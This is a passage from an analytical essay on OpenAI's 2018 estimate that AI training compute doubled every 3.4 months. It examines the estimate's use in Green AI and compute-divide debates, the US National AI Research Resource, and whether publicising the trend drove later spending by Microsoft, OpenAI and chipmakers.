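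A training run's energy use is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one takes. The energy per operation falls as chips improve, so a 300,000-fold rise in operations means a smaller rise in energy use. OpenAI noted in the 2018 post that some start-ups were promising chips with substantially more operations per watt within a year or two. Emissions also depend on the carbon released per unit of electricity, which varies from place to place.

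Faster chips accounted for only part of the increase in computing between two of the systems on OpenAI's chart. Neural Architecture Search used about 5,400 times as many operations as AlexNet and about 2,000 times as much GPU time. If each GPU drew the same power, energy use also rose about 2,000-fold.

AI's total energy use depends on how many models people train and how much they use them, so even an exact figure for the largest training runs would be a poor guide to it. In 2018 OpenAI believed that inference already used most of the compute. Schwartz and colleagues similarly wrote that efficient inference could matter more than efficient training once a model was in regular use.

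The figure continued to appear in this literature after the trend had ended. *Position* (2022), a paper that recommends tensor networks, a mathematical technique, as a tool for Green AI, still said that the need for compute was doubling every 3.4 months. It concluded that demand would exceed what hardware could supply and eventually hold back AI. With slower growth, this would still happen, but much later.

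### OpenAI's request and the particle accelerators

In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI asked policymakers to consider increasing funding for academic research, because some types of AI research were clearly becoming "more computationally intensive and therefore expensive". According to a footnote, OpenAI had already asked Congress for academic funding that year, and had suggested to NIST that there should be dedicated compute clusters where universities and companies could test the safety of AI systems together.

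This request follows from the figure more directly than most of the recommendations OpenAI's staff made to Congress. If a field's experiments get more expensive, a grant of the same size pays for fewer of them. But the growth rate of the largest runs can't show how much money universities need, because that depends on which experiments they want to do.

Hernandez went further in his 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, saying that governments should look at giving academics large amounts of compute. He considered this one of the clear conclusions to draw from the trend. "I want academics to have particle accelerators too," he said, adding that it would sound weird if private owners had all of them. Besides fairness, he worried that as the gap in compute widened, researchers in universities and companies would become interested in different questions, and one group would be unable to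 verify the other's work.

Sutskever had used the same comparison to physicists' accelerators in 2017 to explain why OpenAI needed more hardware, but Hernandez's version depends on the fact that physicists share them. Koehler replied that people already knew private companies had far more resources than universities. The graph also showed that companies were spending those resources on compute, which a government could also provide.

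### The compute divide

Five months later, *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) tested whether the need for compute had pushed some universities out of AI research. It used 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI. The rest covered subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing, which deep learning had affected much less.

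Ahmed and Wahed treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a natural experiment, because few people had expected GPUs to make neural networks so successful. They used the generalised synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without it. This method combines the records of other conferences into an artificial comparison that behaves like the AI conferences did before 2012, and continues it to 2019. The difference between this comparison and the actual figures is the estimated effect of deep learning.

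| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The first row covers 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest firms. Their gain is large compared with their average of 23 papers a year at each conference in the full dataset. The losses in the last two rows are relative to the comparison, so these universities may still have published more papers than before. Ahmed and Wahed also found that Microsoft alone had published 3,302 papers at leading AI conferences since 2000, more than the combined 3,173 from the historically Black and Hispanic-serving universities and colleges in their data.

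The study is good evidence that deep learning changed who published AI research. Before 2012, companies' share of papers was similar at AI and other conferences, and afterwards it rose at all ten AI conferences. The evidence that compute was the cause is weaker. Deep learning also raised the value of large private datasets and of experienced researchers, whom companies could pay far more than universities. Ahmed and Wahed analysed the wording of the papers and found that large technology firms published more on deep learning than either group of universities. This fits their explanation that compute was the cause, but access to data or the hiring of researchers could also explain it.

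The gains of the top universities are especially hard to explain by compute alone. According to Ahmed and Wahed, these universities also lacked compute and large datasets, yet they gained almost as much as the companies. The likely reason is that companies preferred to work with them. A paper with authors from both counts once for each group, so a top university could benefit from a company's computers without owning any.

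Ahmed and Wahed cited "AI and Compute" for the 3.4-month doubling time and the division of AI's history into two eras. They attributed the fast growth mainly to specialised hardware, whereas OpenAI had put more weight on the number of chips. OpenAI's explanation would have supported their argument better, because a university can afford a few GPUs but not thousands.

They concluded that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud", which other computer scientists had already proposed. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to make training cheaper, instead cited the compute divide as a reason to reduce the amount of compute training needs.

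### The National AI Research Resource

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, to set up a task force with the White House's science office. The task force would plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system to give researchers and students access to computers, data and training.

In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) wrote that some subfields of AI now needed so much data and compute that "only the very largest private firms can participate". OpenAI's addendum makes a similar argument. But the task force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), cites neither "AI and Compute" nor the study by Ahmed and Wahed in its 55 endnotes. To support its claim of a growing divide in access, the task force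 cited the National Security Commission on AI.

At least two of the task force's members already knew the figure. Oren Etzioni had co-written "Green AI", which reproduced OpenAI's graph, and Fei-Fei Li had testified beside Brockman in 2018. The figure may have influenced the task force through them, but the final report contains no sign of this. The task force could argue for shared computing without citing a doubling time, because universities couldn't afford the computing power that companies could.

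The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, in instalments of $750 million every two years so that the equipment stayed up to date. Running the system would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year.

The actual programme is much smaller so far. NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with partners that included Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private-sector partners, and NSF had announced a permanent operations centre to turn it into a long-term service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million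 a year, about an eighth of the lowest amount the task force had suggested for that work.

The $35 million pays for coordination and doesn't buy any computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Federal agencies, universities and companies provide the computing. NSF is also spending $100 million on regional computing hubs, starting with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a study that NSF requested, reports that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of the hardware are both growing faster than public investment.

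### Does public computing add to the problem?

Public computing makes access more equal by providing more computers, so it adds to the total demand that worried Schwartz and colleagues, though its direct effect is tiny. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. The task force's budget for resources averages $375 million a year, or about 0.04 per cent of that amount.

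The objection is stronger if the aim is to keep up with industry. Training compute for frontier language models grows about 25-fold in the two years between the task force's planned instalments, so a public system would have to grow as fast or fall further behind each time. It would also start far behind, since training Grok 4 alone cost an estimated $490 million, more than the task force wanted to spend on resources for everyone in a year. For researchers who could answer their questions with smaller models, the methods Schwartz and colleagues wanted to encourage would widen access without adding to demand.

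The best reply is Hernandez's point that if only companies can run large experiments, nobody independent can check their results. The task force listed auditing, testing and AI safety among the uses of the resource, and its current goals include AI interpretability (the study of how models work internally), security and trust. Much of this work needs far less compute than a record-setting training run. Testing a finished model means running it rather than training it again, and researchers can repeat many training experiments on a smaller scale.

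This justifies a public system of moderate size, but compute alone isn't enough for independent checks. Researchers can't test a company's model without access to it, and they can't reproduce its training if the company keeps the methods and data secret. The programme also relies partly on the companies whose work most needs checking. OpenAI and Microsoft are among its partners, so researchers testing their models may be using resources those companies supplied.

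## Did publicising the trend help to sustain it?

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true partly because people act on it. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Growth in training compute would be similar if laboratories, chipmakers, investors or governments spent more because OpenAI had reported that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Many of them cited the figure, but they may have done so to support decisions they had already made. Moore's law is the best-known self-fulfilling forecast about technology, and its history shows what a real effect would involve.

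### How Moore's law became a schedule

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made his forecast in 1965 from a graph with five points. His reasoning was economic, as Mollick (2006) explains in a history of Moore's law. Producing a chip cost about the same however many components it carried, so adding components made each one cheaper. But as components were added, defects ruined more chips, and beyond a certain number the cost per component rose again. Moore found that the number of components with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. He saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

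That forecast proved quite accurate, and in 1975 Moore slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years. He later told Mollick that he didn't think anybody had been planning a business around the new version. The law's influence on the industry came later. Van Gerven's obituary, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, reports that Moore eventually thought the law was close to driving the industry, not just describing it. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, engineers came under pressure to deliver breakthroughs every year to keep the industry on the curve.

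The industry's shared roadmaps turned Moore's law from a forecast into a schedule. To shrink its components, a chipmaker needs new materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies. If one supplier is late, the others' investments sit idle. Each company can see from a published timetable when the rest expect to be ready, and it is in each company's interest to keep to the timetable as long as it believes the others will. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a study of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore and his associates promoted the law for this reason. Intel depended on other companies to keep up, and its leaders helped to establish national and then international roadmaps that set the pace.

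### Would chips have improved at that pace anyway?

Much of Moore's law makes sense without any self-fulfilling effect. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, so companies had a reason to do it regardless of any forecast. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the law was inevitable, and credits engineers and market incentives as well as the expectation that the trend would continue.

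Mollick's account of the memory-chip market around 1980 shows how competition alone could enforce a pace, by hurting companies that were late or too ambitious. Almost every computer product needed these chips, and buyers chose them mainly on price. Costs fell quickly as a company made more of them, so whoever sold a new generation first could undercut everyone who came later. American companies were delayed on the 64K generation because they tried to introduce techniques they would need for the next one. Before they had foreign competitors, this would have postponed the whole generation. But Japanese companies upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier.

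Mollick measured 43 memory chips and found that their density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. The US semiconductor industry's national roadmap dates from the 1990s, so it can't have started this pace, though it may have helped to maintain it. The expectation that the pace would continue probably did more to coordinate the timing of improvements than to cause them.

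Moore's law also looks more accurate than it was because people kept revising it. The doubling time went from one year to two, and much of the press later settled on 18 months. Nobody Mollick asked could trace the origin of the 18-month figure. Something similar could happen with AI compute. The 3.4-month doubling ended around 2018, but the trend may seem to have continued ever since if it is taken to mean exponential growth at whatever rate Epoch AI last measured.

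OpenAI's figure was much less suitable as a schedule than Moore's law. The chip industry could double transistor density about every two years for decades, but Carey calculated within two months of OpenAI's post that training runs on the 3.4-month trend would soon cost more than any company could pay. OpenAI didn't publish a timetable for future runs, and suppliers had no equivalent of the semiconductor roadmaps to help them coordinate their work around the figure. A laboratory with a smaller training run could also still compete for customers through better algorithms or data.

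### Four ways the figure could have raised spending

The figure could still have raised spending without becoming a formal schedule. There are four plausible routes, and each would have left different evidence.

| Route | How it would work | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories match rivals | A laboratory plans a larger run because it expects competitors to follow the trend | Plans that take their target from the trend, and record runs close to the line |
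| Chipmakers build for expected demand | A chipmaker expands production before it has the orders | Production plans based on the growth rate, and plentiful chips |
| Investors fund both | An investor pays for larger runs or more chips because the trend suggests they will be needed | Investment memos that use the rate, and money that arrives before results or revenue |
| Governments add money | Officials treat the trend as a reason to subsidise computing | Budget documents that cite it, and public spending large enough to affect the total |

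Some of this evidence also fits other explanations. Investors often pay before a company has revenue, for example, and a laboratory can copy a rival without having seen OpenAI's graph. The documents are therefore better evidence than the spending patterns, although the patterns can rule out some explanations.

### The stalled record and OpenAI's earlier plans

The compute used in the largest known training run less than doubled between 2018 and early 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. If laboratories had planned their runs to match the trend, the record would have kept rising at something like the published rate. Without OpenAI's post, the record would still have been at least as high as AlphaGo Zero's, because a record can't fall, so publicity added less than one doubling in those years.

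Publicising the trend may have had a later effect, because large computing projects take time to fund and build. But OpenAI, which later trained GPT-3 and GPT-4, already wanted more compute before it published its post. In 2017, its leaders expected compute to grow roughly tenfold a year. In June of that year, Elon Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs for the Dota project, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. In August, Sam Altman put the need at about $300 million at Microsoft's list prices, in an email quoted by Sherwood News. OpenAI's total computing costs for 2017 were about a tenth of that, according to Brockman's later account.

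Sutskever also expected OpenAI to raise its next round of funding by demonstrating better AI. In a 2017 email that OpenAI released, he wrote that its need for money would grow in "lockstep with increased magnitude of results". He did not suggest that a chart of other companies' training runs would help to raise it.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Microsoft turned down OpenAI's request in 2017 and invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI published its analysis between these two decisions, so Microsoft is a useful test case for whether the figure influenced investors.

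Microsoft's executives refused mainly because of the price. Jason Zander, who worked on its cloud business, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", though he saw some benefit in such a large customer because it would push Microsoft to expand its fleet of machines and supply chain. In January 2018 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

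By June 2019 Scott was much more interested. He emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. He also wrote that Gmail's automatic completion of sentences was "getting scarily good" and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale" (Business Insider, 2024). In another passage of the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) wrote that what interested him about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain was "the scale of their ambition", which was shaping everything from their data centres to their chips. Nadella replied the same day that this explained why he wanted to do the deal.

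Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. Gates had wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI instead. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing than from the capped return on the investment. This gave Microsoft a reason to encourage OpenAI's growth even if no other laboratory was growing.

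None of these reasons depends on OpenAI's graph. Scott's email is good evidence that companies respond to the scale of their rivals, but he learned about Google's lead by looking into the company's capabilities and using its products. Microsoft also knew by March 2018, two months before the analysis appeared, that OpenAI planned a commercial arm.

The evidence is incomplete, however. The public version of Scott's email is partly blacked out, and GeekWire notes that Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his case. OpenAI could have shown Microsoft the graph in a presentation that has not become public. Even if it did, the executives gave other reasons when they discussed the deal among themselves.

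### GPT-3, ChatGPT and revenue

Training compute began to grow quickly again around 2020, and several events after the 2018 post explain this better than the post itself does. The first was OpenAI's January 2020 work on scaling laws, which let a company estimate how much better a larger language model would perform before paying to train it.

GPT-3 then gave investors and customers a large model they could judge for themselves. Microsoft licensed it exclusively in September 2020, and in March 2021 agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. ChatGPT didn't appear until 30 November 2022. GPT-4, which used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, followed less than four months later, so OpenAI must have planned it before knowing how popular ChatGPT would be. ChatGPT's popularity therefore can't explain the increase in compute, but the success of earlier language models and Microsoft's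 money can.

Microsoft also began planning its next investment before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report on his testimony. He was referring to Microsoft's early partnership with IBM, whose personal computers ran Microsoft's software. Microsoft also wanted evidence of sales. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in her notes that OpenAI's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to meet that goal to justify the investment.

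ChatGPT explains the much larger boom that followed. The chatbot reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI could serve only 6 million people a day and had turned away 50 million who tried to sign up. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold that year, according to Epoch AI, then grew by about 70 per cent a year. The 2023 jump came almost five years after OpenAI's analysis but just after ChatGPT became popular, which makes the analysis an unlikely cause.

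Revenue became a stronger explanation as sales grew. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Revenue covered only part of OpenAI's spending, though. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The other $21 billion had to come from investors, lenders or its reserves, and people who provide such money must expect growth. The belief that AI would keep growing therefore helped to pay for compute. By 2025, however, investors could base that belief on OpenAI's users and sales, which were better evidence of its prospects than a chart ending in 2017.

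### What the spending figures show

The 2018 trend was measured in operations, so spending could rise more slowly than compute as chips became cheaper. By Carey's estimates of how quickly prices were falling, a company following the trend would have had to spend six to nine times more on its largest training run each year. Actual spending has grown much more slowly.

| Spending | Period | Growth per year |
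|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most compute-intensive training runs | Since 2016 | 2.4-fold |
| Nvidia's AI-related sales | 2023 | More than 4-fold |
| Nvidia's AI-related sales | After 2023 | About 1.7-fold |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies | Recent years | About 1.7-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure | 2023–2026 | 4-fold |

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the largest cloud and internet companies to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 on AI-related capital, meaning long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. If that was 1.7 times the previous year's total, they spent about $400 billion in 2025. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

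These companies are willing to commit enormous sums, but nothing in the figures suggests that they were aiming for the 2018 growth rate. Even Nvidia's growth in its exceptional year was below that rate. The rows in the table also cover different periods, so they can't show which kind of spending drove the others.

### OpenAI's compute bill from 2017 to 2026

Brockman gave a rare view of one laboratory's total spending when he testified in Musk's lawsuit on 5 May 2026. He said OpenAI's computing costs had been about $30 million in 2017 and would be $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The doubling time follows from those two numbers:

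- $50 billion ÷ $30 million ≈ 1,700-fold growth
- the base-2 logarithm of 1,700 is about 10.7, so spending doubled 10.7 times
- nine years, or 108 months, ÷ 10.7 ≈ 10 months per doubling.

This is about 2.3-fold growth a year. At sixfold a year, the low end of what Carey's estimates imply, OpenAI's spending would have reached about $300 trillion in 2026, more than twice the world's annual economic output.

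The compute OpenAI bought grew faster than its spending because chips improved. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would have about tripled each year, doubling every 7.7 months.

The starting figure is also uncertain. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 million for $60 million worth of computing under a deal that began in 2016. If Brockman's $30 million was the list price of the computing OpenAI used, OpenAI might have paid only about $5 million for it at the same discount. Spending would then have grown 10,000-fold, doubling every 8 months. Either way, spending grew much more slowly than the 2018 trend.

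Brockman's totals cover everything OpenAI uses computers for, so they don't show how much it spent on training runs alone. By 2026 OpenAI, which had no mass-market product in 2017, was also serving ChatGPT to a huge number of people. Its total of $30 million for 2017 was about three times Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. In 2025 it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing, more than 30 times the estimated $490 million for Grok 4, the largest known run. Most of the increase in OpenAI's spending must therefore have paid for something other than larger record runs.

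### Chip supply and public money

AI companies repeatedly found chips scarce, which suggests that chipmakers had not expanded production to keep up with elevenfold annual growth. A general chip shortage began in 2020, and OpenAI ran out of capacity for ChatGPT in early 2023. In 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent, and Epoch AI thinks heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic was probably the cause. Axios reported that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

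The scarcity of chips doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since a chipmaker could have raised production somewhat because of OpenAI's figure and still fallen short of demand. But it suggests that supply followed demand. It also means that chip supply limited growth and doesn't explain why companies wanted more chips. Better and cheaper chips did make larger training runs affordable, as they had for decades before anyone published the trend.

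Governments had an important role in the memory-chip market that Mollick describes. Japan's government contributed a quarter of a billion dollars, 40 per cent of the total cost, to the research programme that helped its companies to catch up. Public spending on AI computing has been far too small to have a similar effect on the trend, and the NAIRR Task Force's final report didn't cite OpenAI's figure. There is therefore little evidence that publicising the trend helped to sustain it through government spending.

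### Did the figure make large budgets seem normal?

Compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months, so publicity cannot have sustained that rate. It is harder to say whether growth at a lower rate would have been slower still without OpenAI's post, or whether the post just made very large budgets seem normal. If it did the latter, an executive might never have planned around the 3.4-month figure but might have been less surprised by a request for $1 billion.

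This last claim is the most promising basis for arguing that publicity had an effect. OpenAI had to persuade people to pay for computing long before its sales could cover the cost. Brockman reportedly gave the doubling as a reason for raising capital, and OpenAI linked to the analysis when it announced its for-profit company. Scott wrote about the scale of rival laboratories' ambition just over a year after OpenAI published the best-known measurement of it. People also seldom cite the source of something they take for granted, so such influence could leave hardly any trace in their emails. Belief in exponential growth can also persist long after the original rate has changed, as it did with Moore's law.

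Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 analysis and the scaling-law paper, then went on to lead Anthropic, whose spending on compute has grown fourfold a year. The research may well have strengthened his belief in larger models. But that would be an effect of doing the analysis, and it could have happened even if OpenAI had kept the results private.

The best argument against publicity having had a substantial effect is that the trend had run for more than five years before OpenAI published it. Compute rose 300,000-fold as researchers learned to use more chips and companies saw better results, without a well-known growth rate to follow. After OpenAI publicised the trend, the compute used in the largest training runs almost stopped rising. When growth resumed, the people who paid for it gave other reasons, such as Google's lead, the promise of language models and sales of cloud computing. These reasons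 are enough to explain Microsoft's decisions, and ChatGPT and revenue explain most of what came later.

Publicity could even have slowed spending. Schwartz and colleagues, like Lohn and Musser, used OpenAI's figure to argue against relying on ever more compute, and anyone persuaded by Garfinkel's pessimistic reading would have had less reason to invest. But there is no evidence that these critics changed a company's budget either.

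This evidence is considerably stronger against an effect on growth than for one. It remains plausible that publicising the trend changed what people considered a normal budget, mainly because such an effect would be so hard to detect. However, investors did question ever larger budgets. In April 2026 Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares, and that Anthropic had shown more discipline.

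### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records would be those people wrote before committing money. For Microsoft's first investment, these include OpenAI's presentations to the company in 2018 and 2019, the blacked-out parts of Scott's email and any papers sent to Microsoft's board. For chipmakers, they include demand forecasts and the factory orders based on them. Investment memos from venture capital firms and budget justifications from government departments would also be useful.

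A copy of the graph in one of these documents would show that someone used it to persuade. Showing that it changed the decision would require a budget calculated from the growth rate, or an earlier draft with a smaller budget. It would also help if the people involved had said at the time that the figure changed their minds. Their recollections years later would be weaker evidence, especially if the investment had turned out well.

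OpenAI's recent presentations to investors deal directly with compute. In February 2026 it gave them a spending target of about $600 billion for the period to 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised the target to $856 billion in a July presentation. The calculations behind that increase would show whether OpenAI started from expected sales, the needs of future models or a growth trend. The equivalent calculations from 2018 and 2019 would be more valuable, because investors then had much less revenue by which to judge the company.

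The figure would be fairly easy to trace, because a memo that mentions a 300,000-fold increase or a 3.5-month doubling time very probably draws on OpenAI's analysis, even if it doesn't name the source. General claims about rapid growth would be harder to trace, since they could have other sources, including the writer's own experience of chip shortages.
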